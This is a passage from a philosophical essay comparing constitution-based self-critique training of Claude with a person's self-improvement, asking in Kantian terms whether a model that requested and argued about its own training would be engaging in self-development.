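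None of this training is self-development yet, although one step comes close. To produce the examples of advice, Claude drafted an answer, compared it with the constitution and rewrote it, and the researchers then trained a model on the improved version. Anna might do much the same if she asked herself each evening where she had fallen short of Clara that day. But she would have set herself the task, whereas Claude was instructed to do it, using a standard that other people had written. A model that asked for such training, could explain what it hoped to become better at, and could argue that part of the standard was mistaken would be doing something much closer to what Kant thought people owe themselves. Its developers would then have to decide how far to let its arguments change the standard.
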